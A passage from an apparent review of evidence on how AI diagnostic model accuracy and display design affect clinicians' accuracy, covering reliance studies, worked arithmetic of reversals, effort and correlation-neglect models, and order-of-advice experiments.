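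A smaller experiment with conversational AI found a difference in the same direction. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 patients each, choosing among three possible lung conditions. The researchers set how often the AI gave wrong suggestions, and every doctor worked with both a high-reliability and a low-reliability version. The doctors were correct in 97.5% of cases with the high-reliability version and 95.5% with the low-reliability one. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about nine answers out of 440. Because the doctors got nearly every answer right, neither version had much room to help. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether the low-reliability version did any harm.

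*How AI tools impact radiologists differently* (Axis Imaging News) describes a study with a similar result, in which more accurate tools improved radiologists' performance and poor tools worsened it.

Harada and colleagues' *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) examined AI quality case by case. At a Japanese medical university, physicians read 16 vignettes and had two minutes to list up to three possible diagnoses for each. One randomly assigned group also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system. An answer counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis. The AI's accuracy on a case predicted the physicians' accuracy on it.

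As in the ECG experiments, the same cases may have been difficult for both the computer and the physicians, so this association could arise even if the lists had no effect. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians were less accurate on cases that the AI got wrong even when they saw no prediction. The association is therefore weaker evidence than Jabbour and colleagues' comparison, in which the researchers controlled the advice.

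None of these studies found that clinicians did worse with the better model. But they tested few pairs of models, and none varied both model quality and whether the output was visible, so they don't rule out that clinicians do worse with a high-quality model than with a medium-quality one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a hiring experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse. In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can lower joint accuracy. These results make a similar effect conceivable in clinicians, but they don't show that it happens.

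### Assisted clinicians compared with the model alone

Clinicians with AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the model would alone. They gain only part of the model's advantage, but this doesn't mean that a weaker model would have served them better.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalyses two studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma. Both studies recorded clinicians' judgements of the same cases with and without AI, along with the model's own predictions. The reanalysis divides 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgement of one case, into six settings.

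Khosravi and Huo scored probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If someone gives a probability *p* that a patient has the disease, the score is:

score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A clinician who gives an 80% probability of melanoma scores 0.96 if the patient has it and 0.36 if not. Clinicians therefore score higher when they are confident when right and cautious when wrong, whereas simple accuracy does not take confidence into account.

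In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians without it, but lower than the model alone. We can use the published differences to calculate how far the model outscored unaided clinicians, and how much of that gap clinicians closed when they saw its output.

| Setting | Model's lead over unaided clinicians | Clinicians' gain with AI | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
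| Chest X-ray, design 2, with patient history | 0.0167 | 0.0024 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | 0.0231 | 0.0056 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with patient history | 0.0263 | 0.0106 | 40% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 0.0431 | 0.0185 | 43% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 0.1041 | 0.0713 | 68% |
| Melanoma, AI only | 0.1042 | 0.0836 | 80% |

Clinicians generally gained more where the model had a larger lead over them, as we would expect if better models help more. But part of this pattern arises because the lead and the gain are both measured from the clinicians' unaided score. If clinicians happened to do badly unaided, both figures would go up. The six settings also come from only two studies, and the chest X-ray and melanoma settings differ in much more than the quality of the model.

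In two of the chest X-ray settings, both with patient history, the gain over unaided clinicians was small enough that it could be due to chance. Aided clinicians fell short of the model by 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors, which is fairly convincing for the results as a group but less so for each one individually. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, and their first look may have influenced the second.

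These results limit how far blind copying can explain a reversal. A clinician who copied the model every time would get the same score as the model. Copying a high-quality model could therefore leave clinicians worse off only if they would have scored higher with a medium-quality model than the high-quality model scores alone. Khosravi and Huo's clinicians scored lower on average than the model they were using, so copying it would have raised their score. In settings like these, a reversal would require clinicians to do something other than copy, such as rejecting more of the better model's correct advice.

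The same gap appears in larger collections of studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 health care studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Teams of clinicians and AI sometimes outperformed both the clinician alone and the model alone, but less often than expected.

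Physicians do not always gain much from a model that performs far better than they do. In a study by Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a test of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports these figures, which show that access to the model closed only two points of the 18-point gap. If a medium-quality model had been tested under the same conditions and its users had happened to score 78%, it would have appeared to help more than GPT-4, even though neither model had much effect.

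### How chance or study design could produce a reversal

When few clinicians use each model, the worse model can appear better by chance. Suppose that accuracy varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of six points, and that clinicians are on average two points more accurate with the high-quality model than with the medium-quality one. If five clinicians use each model, the medium-quality group will score higher about 30% of the time because of who is in it. With 50 clinicians per model, this would happen about 5% of the time. A study that compares separate groups also needs about 2,600 readings per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%, and more if each clinician contributes many readings.

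One participant can account for most of the average improvement in a small study. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* had three radiologists look for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. With AI, their average specificity rose 15.9 points, from 77.1% to 93.0%. But one radiologist started at 55% and improved by 37.6 points, while the other two improved by about five points on average. If two such studies tested different models, and only one included a radiologist like this, the difference between their results would be due more to that radiologist than to the models.

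In the study that Axis Imaging News describes, radiologists who performed well or poorly at baseline continued to do so with or without AI. A group with stronger readers will therefore tend to score higher whichever model it uses, even when the groups are large.

Even the same readers can perform differently from one session to the next. *Elbow trauma in children* tested two AI models with eight radiologists. Their specificity was 89% with the first model and 83% with the second. Half of this six-point gap was present before they saw any AI output, when their specificity was 89% in the readings for the first model and 86% in the readings for the second. The other three points may be a real effect, since the drop from 86% to 83% with the second model was statistically significant, but they are no larger than the difference between the two unaided readings.

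If the arms of a study use different cases, their accuracy can differ even when clinicians behave identically. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an accuracy of 80% if half of the patients have the disease and 74% if only a fifth do. A medium-quality model tested on the first set of patients would therefore appear six points better than a high-quality model tested on the second. Differences in case difficulty can also distort the comparison, even if the same share of patients in each arm has the disease.

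Order effects arise when each clinician uses both models. If everyone uses the high-quality model first, the practice they gain should improve their performance with the medium-quality one. But they may also keep habits from the first model, such as accepting suggestions quickly, which would worsen their performance when the suggestions become less reliable. A fixed order could therefore create a reversal or hide one. Chu and colleagues varied the order across their doctors to reduce this problem.

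A report can also appear to show a reversal if it describes only the cases in which the advice was wrong. In this hypothetical example, the medium-quality model is right 80% of the time and the high-quality model 95%.

| | Medium-quality model | High-quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right | 85% | 90% |
| Clinicians' accuracy when the advice is wrong | 50% | 30% |
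| Clinicians' accuracy over all cases | 78% | 87% |

When the advice is wrong, clinicians do much worse with the high-quality model, perhaps because they have learned to trust it. But across all cases they do nine points better with it, because they receive wrong advice only a quarter as often.

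## Why a more accurate model can make clinicians less accurate

A more accurate model gives clinicians fewer wrong suggestions, but they may catch a smaller share of the wrong suggestions it does give. If that share falls far enough, clinicians will be less accurate than with a weaker model. No known clinical study has found this reversal, but we can calculate how far the share would have to fall, and research outside medicine gives some idea of whether a fall that large is likely.

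### The arithmetic of a reversal

An identity gives a clinician's accuracy, *A*, when she can see a model's output:

A = qa + (1 − q)b

Here *q* is the model's accuracy, *a* is the share of cases the clinician gets right when the model is right, and *b* is the share she gets right when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. If she is right in 95% of those 80 cases (76) and 60% of the other 20 (12), her accuracy is 88%. The identity holds however she thinks, because it only counts cases in two groups.

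In this hypothetical example, a better model makes her slightly worse.

| | Medium-quality model | High-quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (*q*) | 80% | 90% |
| Clinician right when the model is right (*a*) | 95% | 96% |
| Clinician right when the model is wrong (*b*) | 60% | 10% |
| Clinician's accuracy (*A*) | 88.0% | 87.4% |

If *a* and *b* had stayed the same, the better model would have raised her accuracy to 91.5%. The small rise in *a* adds another 0.9 points. But the fall in *b* from 60% to 10%, which affects a tenth of the cases, lowers her accuracy by 5 points, more than the 4.4 points gained from the other two changes.

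To find the break-even value of *b*, we set her accuracy with the high-quality model equal to 88%:

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10b = 0.88, so b = 0.16

The clinician catches 60% of the weaker model's errors. She does worse with the better model only if she catches fewer than 16% of its errors, which would be a very large drop.

Over-reliance alone can't produce this reversal, since copying the high-quality model every time would give her 90%. She scores 87.4% because, in every 100 cases, she corrects the model in one and wrongly overrules it in 3.6. If she were right in more than about 97.8% of the cases where the model is right, she would score higher with the high-quality model than with the less accurate one, even if she caught none of its errors. The reversal in this example therefore requires her to miss nearly all of the high-quality model's mistakes and also reject some of its correct advice.

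### When sensitivity and specificity both fall

The same identity applies separately to patients with and without the disease:

sensitivity = (model's sensitivity × a₁) + (1 − model's sensitivity) × b₁

specificity = (model's specificity × a₀) + (1 − model's specificity) × b₀

The subscript is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for patients without it. So *b*₁ is the share of the model's missed diagnoses that the clinician catches, and *b*₀ is the share of its false alarms that she dismisses.

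Sensitivity and specificity both fall only if the clinician drops below the break-even value both for patients with the disease and for those without it. If the figures in the example hold for each group, both measures fall from 88.0% to 87.4%. But if she still dismisses 30% of the better model's false alarms, her specificity rises to 89.4% while her sensitivity falls to 87.4%. Her overall accuracy would then fall only if more than 70% of her patients had the disease, and the proportion in screening is far lower.

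A greater willingness to diagnose disease can't explain a fall in both measures, because it raises *b*₁ and lowers *b*₀. The clinician would have to become worse at spotting both kinds of error, perhaps because she has stopped checking the model's results, whether positive or negative. A fall in sensitivity alone seems more likely in screening, where a positive result usually leads to further tests and a negative one often doesn't.

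### Why clinicians might catch fewer of a better model's errors

Checking the model's advice takes effort, and a clinician who expects the model to be right has less reason to check. She may open fewer earlier scans or spend less time looking at the current one.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice, even for someone who looks carefully. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day sees ten wrong suggestions from a model that errs 20% of the time, but one from a model that errs 2% of the time. With the more accurate model, she has fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like, and when she disagrees with it she may reasonably suspect that she is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that *b* falls for this reason as models improve.

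A better model's remaining errors may also be concentrated in difficult cases. If so, *b* falls without a change in the clinician's behaviour. Suppose that the medium-quality model errs in 20 of 100 cases, ten fairly easy and ten hard, and that the clinician catches nine of the easy errors and three of the hard ones. An improved version corrects the ten easy errors. Her *b* drops from 60% to 30% because only the hard cases are left. But if *a* stays at 95%, her accuracy rises from 88.0% to 88.5%, because she now gets correct advice on ten more cases. A fall in *b* therefore does not prove that a better model has done harm.

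The result can be different if the better model makes new errors rather than just some of the old ones. The medium-quality model might err in cases that the clinician finds easy, while the high-quality model errs in half as many cases, all of them hard for her. The figures in the first table could arise this way even if she worked just as carefully with both models. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Bansal and colleagues reported in a 2019 study of updates to AI systems that a more capable AI can hurt a team's performance.

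The more strongly a clinician's errors correlate with the model's, the fewer of its mistakes she can catch, even if its advice doesn't influence her. Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone and the model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, she would be right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, she would be right in only 32% of them. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a correlation threshold above which no rule for combining two answers and their stated confidence can beat the more accurate of the two decision-makers. Their simple formula for the threshold is an approximation for performance near chance, so it doesn't give a usable number for an accurate diagnostic model. The theory also doesn't cover discussions in which people and AI come up with new answers.

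### A model of effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, gives a mathematical account of how better AI can reduce effort. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The distribution of scores depends on the AI's precision, *k*:

density of s for a good candidate = k × s^(k − 1)

density of s for a bad candidate = k × (1 − s)^(k − 1)

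When *k* is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As *k* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If half of the candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good:

P(good) = s^(k − 1) ÷ [s^(k − 1) + (1 − s)^(k − 1)]

The recruiter can accept what the score implies or investigate the candidate herself. Investigating always reveals the truth but reduces her utility by *C*, where a correct decision is worth 1. She therefore investigates only when P(good) is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, she investigates unless the score makes her at least 90% sure either way.

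A more precise AI makes the clinician sure more often, so she investigates fewer candidates, and some of those she no longer investigates are the AI's mistakes. With *C* at 0.1, the formulas give these results.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 75.0% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 93.8% | 20% | 98.9% |
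| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

Joint accuracy falls and then recovers as the AI improves, a relationship Dell'Acqua calls U-shaped. The recruiter has good reason to check less. Moving from the 75% AI to the 87.5% one lowers her accuracy by 0.6 points but halves her work, which leaves her better off in the model. Her employer, or in medicine the patient, bears the extra errors without sharing the saved effort.

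In Dell'Acqua's model, investigation is always correct, so a recruiter who ignores the AI and investigates everyone is never wrong, and no AI could improve on her decisions. This assumption also explains his result that people who underestimate the AI make better decisions. He notes that if investigation were imperfect, the curve would be J-shaped, and high-precision AI would do better than no AI.

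This assumption matters a lot for diagnosis, because a careful look at a mammogram can still give the wrong answer. Suppose that investigation is right 90% of the time and still costs 0.1. The recruiter then investigates unless the AI makes her at least 80% sure. Her accuracy is 90.0% with the 75% AI and 93.7% with the 87.5% one, so the reversal between these two AIs disappears, although her accuracy still dips very slightly at lower levels of precision.

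### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters rather than clinicians. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four applications without AI and eight under their assigned condition, receiving feedback on all 12. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for the group without AI.

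| Recruiters' AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The evidence that the better AI reduced recruiters' effort is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. But they did not open significantly more sections, so they may have thought longer about the same information.

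The evidence that the better AI reduced accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored recruiters on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account. The group with the 75% AI averaged 7.37 and the group with the 85% AI averaged 7.16, a borderline difference (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments). He had registered both measures in advance. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the better AI led to more wrong decisions.

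We can estimate *a* and *b* in this experiment by combining the identity with a second equation, which comes from the rate at which recruiters followed the AI. With the 75% AI, recruiters were right in roughly 69% of cases when the AI was right (*a*) and 95% when it was wrong (*b*). With the 85% AI, *a* was about 78% and *b* about 52%. This rise in *a* and steep fall in *b* is the pattern needed for a reversal. But the 95% is hard to believe, because recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. The weaker AI may have erred mainly on candidates whom people found easy to judge, or the adjusted averages may not be exactly consistent with each other.

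"Falling asleep" also explains only part of the lost accuracy because, as in the worked example, people rejected good advice as well as missing errors. A recruiter who copied every answer from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more than either group. Even the recruiters with a perfect AI, who knew that it was almost never wrong, overruled it in about 15% of cases.

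Dell'Acqua estimates that recruiters' accuracy fell because they followed the better AI more often. This estimate is unconvincing because Dell'Acqua attributes the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups to how often they followed the AI, although the quality of the recommendations also differed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A model could also mislead clinicians if they treat its advice as new information when it is based on things they have already seen. Suppose a doctor notices a shadow on an X-ray and leans towards pneumonia. The model then reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she takes this as independent confirmation, she counts the shadow twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

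*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models the person's and the AI's evidence as collections of cues. Some cues are available to both. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each side's evidence adds up to a number, *E*, which is positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. The person decides by the sign of a weighted sum:

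w_H × E_H + w_A × E_A

The subscripts stand for the human and the AI. If *h* and *m* are the human's and the AI's capability, meaning how informative their evidence is, a perfectly rational person uses these weights:

w_H = (h − mλ) ÷ (h − mλ²)

w_A = h(1 − λ) ÷ (h − mλ²)

With no overlap, both weights are 1, and she adds the evidence together. As the overlap approaches 1, the AI's weight falls to 0, because its advice adds nothing to what she already knows. A rational person with AI is always at least as accurate as either the person or the AI alone.

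A person who neglects the overlap keeps her own weight at 1 and gives the AI a fixed weight, β, which represents trust. If β is 1, her accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ[(h + m) ÷ √(2(h + (1 + 2λ)m))]

Φ converts the strength of the evidence into the probability of a correct answer, using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone and shares 90% of the AI's cues, the model gives these results.

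| AI's accuracy alone | Person who neglects the overlap | Rational person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 67% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 77% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

As the AI improves from useless to 67% accurate, the person who neglects the overlap gets slightly worse, because the AI gives her more evidence to double-count and too little new evidence to make up for the mistake. Once the AI improves further, the new evidence outweighs the double-counting.

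This decline occurs only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. A person who fully trusts the AI would have to share more than half of its cues, and one who gives it half as much weight would have to share more than three quarters. Distrust gives some protection because it reduces the weight of the repeated evidence.

The accuracy formula also limits which pairs of AIs can show a reversal. If overlap and trust stay the same, the weaker AI must have less than half of the person's capability, and the stronger one must still be less capable than the person. For someone who is right 80% of the time alone, the weaker AI must be less than about 72% accurate and the stronger one less than 80%. Double-counting therefore can't explain a reversal if the stronger AI outperforms unaided clinicians.

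A change in how many cues the AI shares with the clinician can cause a larger reversal, even if she is rational. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own. With an 80% accurate AI that shares 30% of its cues with her, she reaches about 85%. With an 81% accurate AI that shares 90% of its cues, she reaches only 81%. The more accurate AI helps her less because most of its cues are ones she already has, not because she relies on it too much.

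The only data in the paper come from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered first alone and then with either GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The estimated overlap between the participants' evidence and the AI's was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and participants gave the AI about a quarter of the weight a rational person would. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before a better AI could do harm. Participants were more accurate with the better AI (85.1% against 79.5%). Clinicians may share far more evidence with a diagnostic model, since both often use the same image, but this experiment can't show how much.

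### Beating the clinician and beating the AI

As in the chest X-ray and melanoma studies, a clinician can gain from a model and still do worse than the model alone. In the example with the high-quality model, one who is right 80% of the time unaided would gain 7.4 points but finish 2.6 points behind the model. Rearranging the identity shows where the shortfall comes from:

A − q = (1 − q)b − q(1 − a)

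The clinician is more accurate than the model if the errors she corrects outnumber the correct answers she overrules. As the model improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overrule. She therefore has to become much more selective about when to disagree.

Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. It lets researchers pool studies that used different scales. On a diagnostic test with a standard deviation of ten points, the gain would be about 6.4 points and the shortfall about 2.3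 points.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a more recent analysis in which AI agents find and code new studies with little human involvement, also finds a shortfall. It estimates the shortfall at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps substantially with the earlier analysis's, so the new estimate is weak evidence that teams have fallen further behind.

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone when people were better than the AI, and fell short of it when the AI was better. The standard of comparison changes with the AI, so falling short of it does not mean that strong AI makes people worse. Suppose that a clinician is right 80% of the time alone. With a 75% accurate model she reaches 83%, three points above her accuracy alone. With a 90% accurate model she reaches 87%, three points below the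 model's accuracy alone. The measure in the meta-analysis would count the first result as a gain and the second as a loss, although her patients get more correct diagnoses with the better model.

ChatBench shows the same pattern with real participants. GPT-4o alone was right on 88.4% of the questions, compared with 85.1% for people using it. When participants disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it about 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. For the weaker Llama model, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the participants, who could read and judge the AI's reasoning.

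The averages in the meta-analysis are a poor guide to any particular diagnostic system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that most of the experiments used simpler systems that predate current language models, and that the results varied enormously. About 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. A 2024 MIT Sloan press release reports that human-AI combinations often fell short on decision tasks, which would include diagnosis, and showed more promise on creative tasks.

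### When the better model should still win

A better model can't lower a clinician's accuracy if *qa* for that model, the share of all cases that she and the model both get right, is at least as large as her accuracy with the weaker model. In the worked example, she was 88% accurate with the medium-quality model and *a* was 96% with the better one, so the better model can't lower her accuracy once its own accuracy reaches about 91.7%. Above that level, she is more accurate with the better model even if she catches none of its errors.

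When a model is rarely wrong, catching fewer of its errors makes little difference to clinicians' accuracy. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists were right despite wrong advice in at most 27 of 5,264 readings. If they had caught none of the model's errors, their accuracy would have fallen by no more than about half a percentage point. Rejecting a few more of its correct diagnoses would lower their accuracy far more.

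A reversal also requires clinicians who were good at catching the weaker model's errors, since otherwise *b* has little room to fall. If a new model makes half as many errors and *a* stays the same, a clinician can do worse only if her old *b* was more than half of *a*. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were right only about a quarter as often with wrong suggestions as with right ones, so halving the errors would have helped them even if they had then followed every wrong suggestion. The most experienced radiologists just meet the condition, with an *a* of 82.3% and a *b* of 45.5%. They would do worse with the better model only if their *b* fell below about 9%, which is less than half the inexperienced radiologists' *b*.

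## Whether and when clinicians see the AI's advice

A hospital chooses how to display a model's advice as well as which model to buy. It can show the advice for all patients, only some, or none. It can show it before or after clinicians make their own judgement, and present it as a verdict or as information to weigh. These choices affect how often clinicians follow the advice, whatever the model's quality. Displays that protect clinicians from wrong advice also tend to reduce the benefit they get from correct advice.

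### Showing the advice or hiding it

Clinicians have to see a model's output to benefit from it or to over-rely on it. In a 2023 experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans, once with a model's output visible and once with it hidden. The researchers randomised which round came first and left 14 days between the two. With the output visible, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% and the average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

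Clinicians who saw the model's output did better than both unaided clinicians and the model itself, whose own diagnosis was right in 90.9% of readings. The pooled experiments in the previous section showed that this is unusual. These clinicians managed it because they could often tell right advice from wrong. The published breakdown of the 8,000 pairs of readings implies that clinicians who had been wrong without the model ended up with the right answer about 97% of the time when the model was right, and that those who had been right without it adopted its mistake about 24% of the time when it was wrong. In the eardrum experiment, the equivalent rates were 51% and 54%.

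The display may have helped, because it showed the model's confidence beside each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses. Even so, the model misled clinicians in 132 readings, most often where the displayed confidence was only 25%. The 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. Hiding the output from everyone would have prevented these 132 errors, but the model would then not have corrected clinicians' mistakes in 833 other readings.

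### How a first answer pulls on later ones

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first answer when making later judgements. A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis before examining a scan may start from that diagnosis and revise it too little when the scan contradicts it. If she makes her own diagnosis first, she may anchor on that instead and revise it too little when the AI correctly disagrees. The order therefore affects whether the AI's answer or the clinician's has the advantage, but it doesn't remove anchoring.

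People may also stick with a decision because they don't want to waste the effort they have spent on it, or because they look mainly for evidence that they were right.

Anchoring is hard to measure, because a clinician who moves towards the AI's answer may be learning from it. Rosbach and colleagues found a mean weight of advice of 0.51 in their tumour-cell experiment, meaning pathologists' final estimates were on average about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's. They interpret this as moderate anchoring. But if a pathologist and an AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is the average of the two, which also gives a weight of 0.5.

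The ordinary variation between two readings of the same image also distorts weight of advice. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 30%, and she happens to estimate 30% on her second reading, her weight of advice is 1, even if she ignored the AI. A better way to test anchoring is to give everyone the same advice and vary only the timing.

### The AI's opinion first or second

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise their answers.

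| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

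The reference diagnosis was a majority vote among radiologists, so the accuracy figures in the table cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The difference was mostly in less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it as present at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%).

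The radiologists who gave a provisional diagnosis changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Their final diagnoses were therefore almost the same as unaided ones, so the experiment is close to a comparison of visible and hidden AI output.

We can use the identity from the previous section to estimate roughly when it is better to show the advice at once. Showing it at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses balance if the AI is right two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, as this one was across all findings, radiologists would gain about 1.6 points from seeing the advice at once. The figures behind these estimates have standard errors of one to four points, so the true break-even could be quite different.

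Overall accuracy was 91% when the AI's advice was shown at once and 90% when it was shown second, but this measure is nearly useless here because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences in performance, and the radiologists had only one image per dog and no clinical history.

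When radiologists marked a finding as present that the AI did not flag, those who saw the AI's advice immediately wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreement with the AI may therefore lead to further checking if a clinician has not yet committed to an answer. But some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on the habits of a few people.

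Radiologists who entered a provisional diagnosis and those who did not both spent about 190 seconds per image on average, but the time varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a real difference. Those who entered a provisional diagnosis still felt that the AI slowed them down more than the other group did.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested whether it matters if physicians see a language model's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and point out where the two disagreed. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In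 the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
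| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI's advice first and those who saw it second both did significantly better than physicians using conventional resources. Those who saw it first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). These parts of the answer matter most to a patient, but this result is one of several comparisons in a trial that its researchers describe as exploratory.

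The 75% figure comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, so it is a good baseline for that group. Some of their improvement, though, may have come from reconsidering the case. Physicians in the AI-first group never answered alone, so we can't rule out that they were slightly better to begin with.

### Why the two experiments give different lessons

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists mostly ignored advice that came after their own diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, advice given in the same order raised physicians' scores by about seven points. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. Fourteen physicians in this group submitted their cases to the AI but never discussed them with it, and all fourteen still changed their answers.

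Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The radiologists had already made 33 yes-or-no decisions about each image and had to revisit them to use the AI. One complained that a wrong flag was "an extra step to 'ignore'". The physicians wrote open-ended answers, which they could improve by adding a diagnosis or a piece of evidence without admitting that they had been wrong. They also saw a table of the points of disagreement and had to decide explicitly whether to revise their answers.

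Other clinicians have been much more willing to revise their diagnoses than the veterinary radiologists. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists gave a diagnosis and then saw an AI agent's suggestion. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses when the agent disagreed. In the same study, clinicians who had the advice throughout their reasoning did about as well as those who saw it after giving a diagnosis, and in some cases better.

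These experiments give only limited support to the common recommendation that clinicians should always judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, to protect them from automation bias. Judging first made the radiologists slightly better at resisting wrong advice, but they also lost most of the benefit of right advice. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so their trial can't show whether physicians who judged first were better protected. None of the experiments found that judging first led to better decisions overall.

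Having clinicians judge first also gives a hospital the record of initial judgements it needs to count positive and negative consultations among its own patients.

### When the AI receives the clinician's answer first
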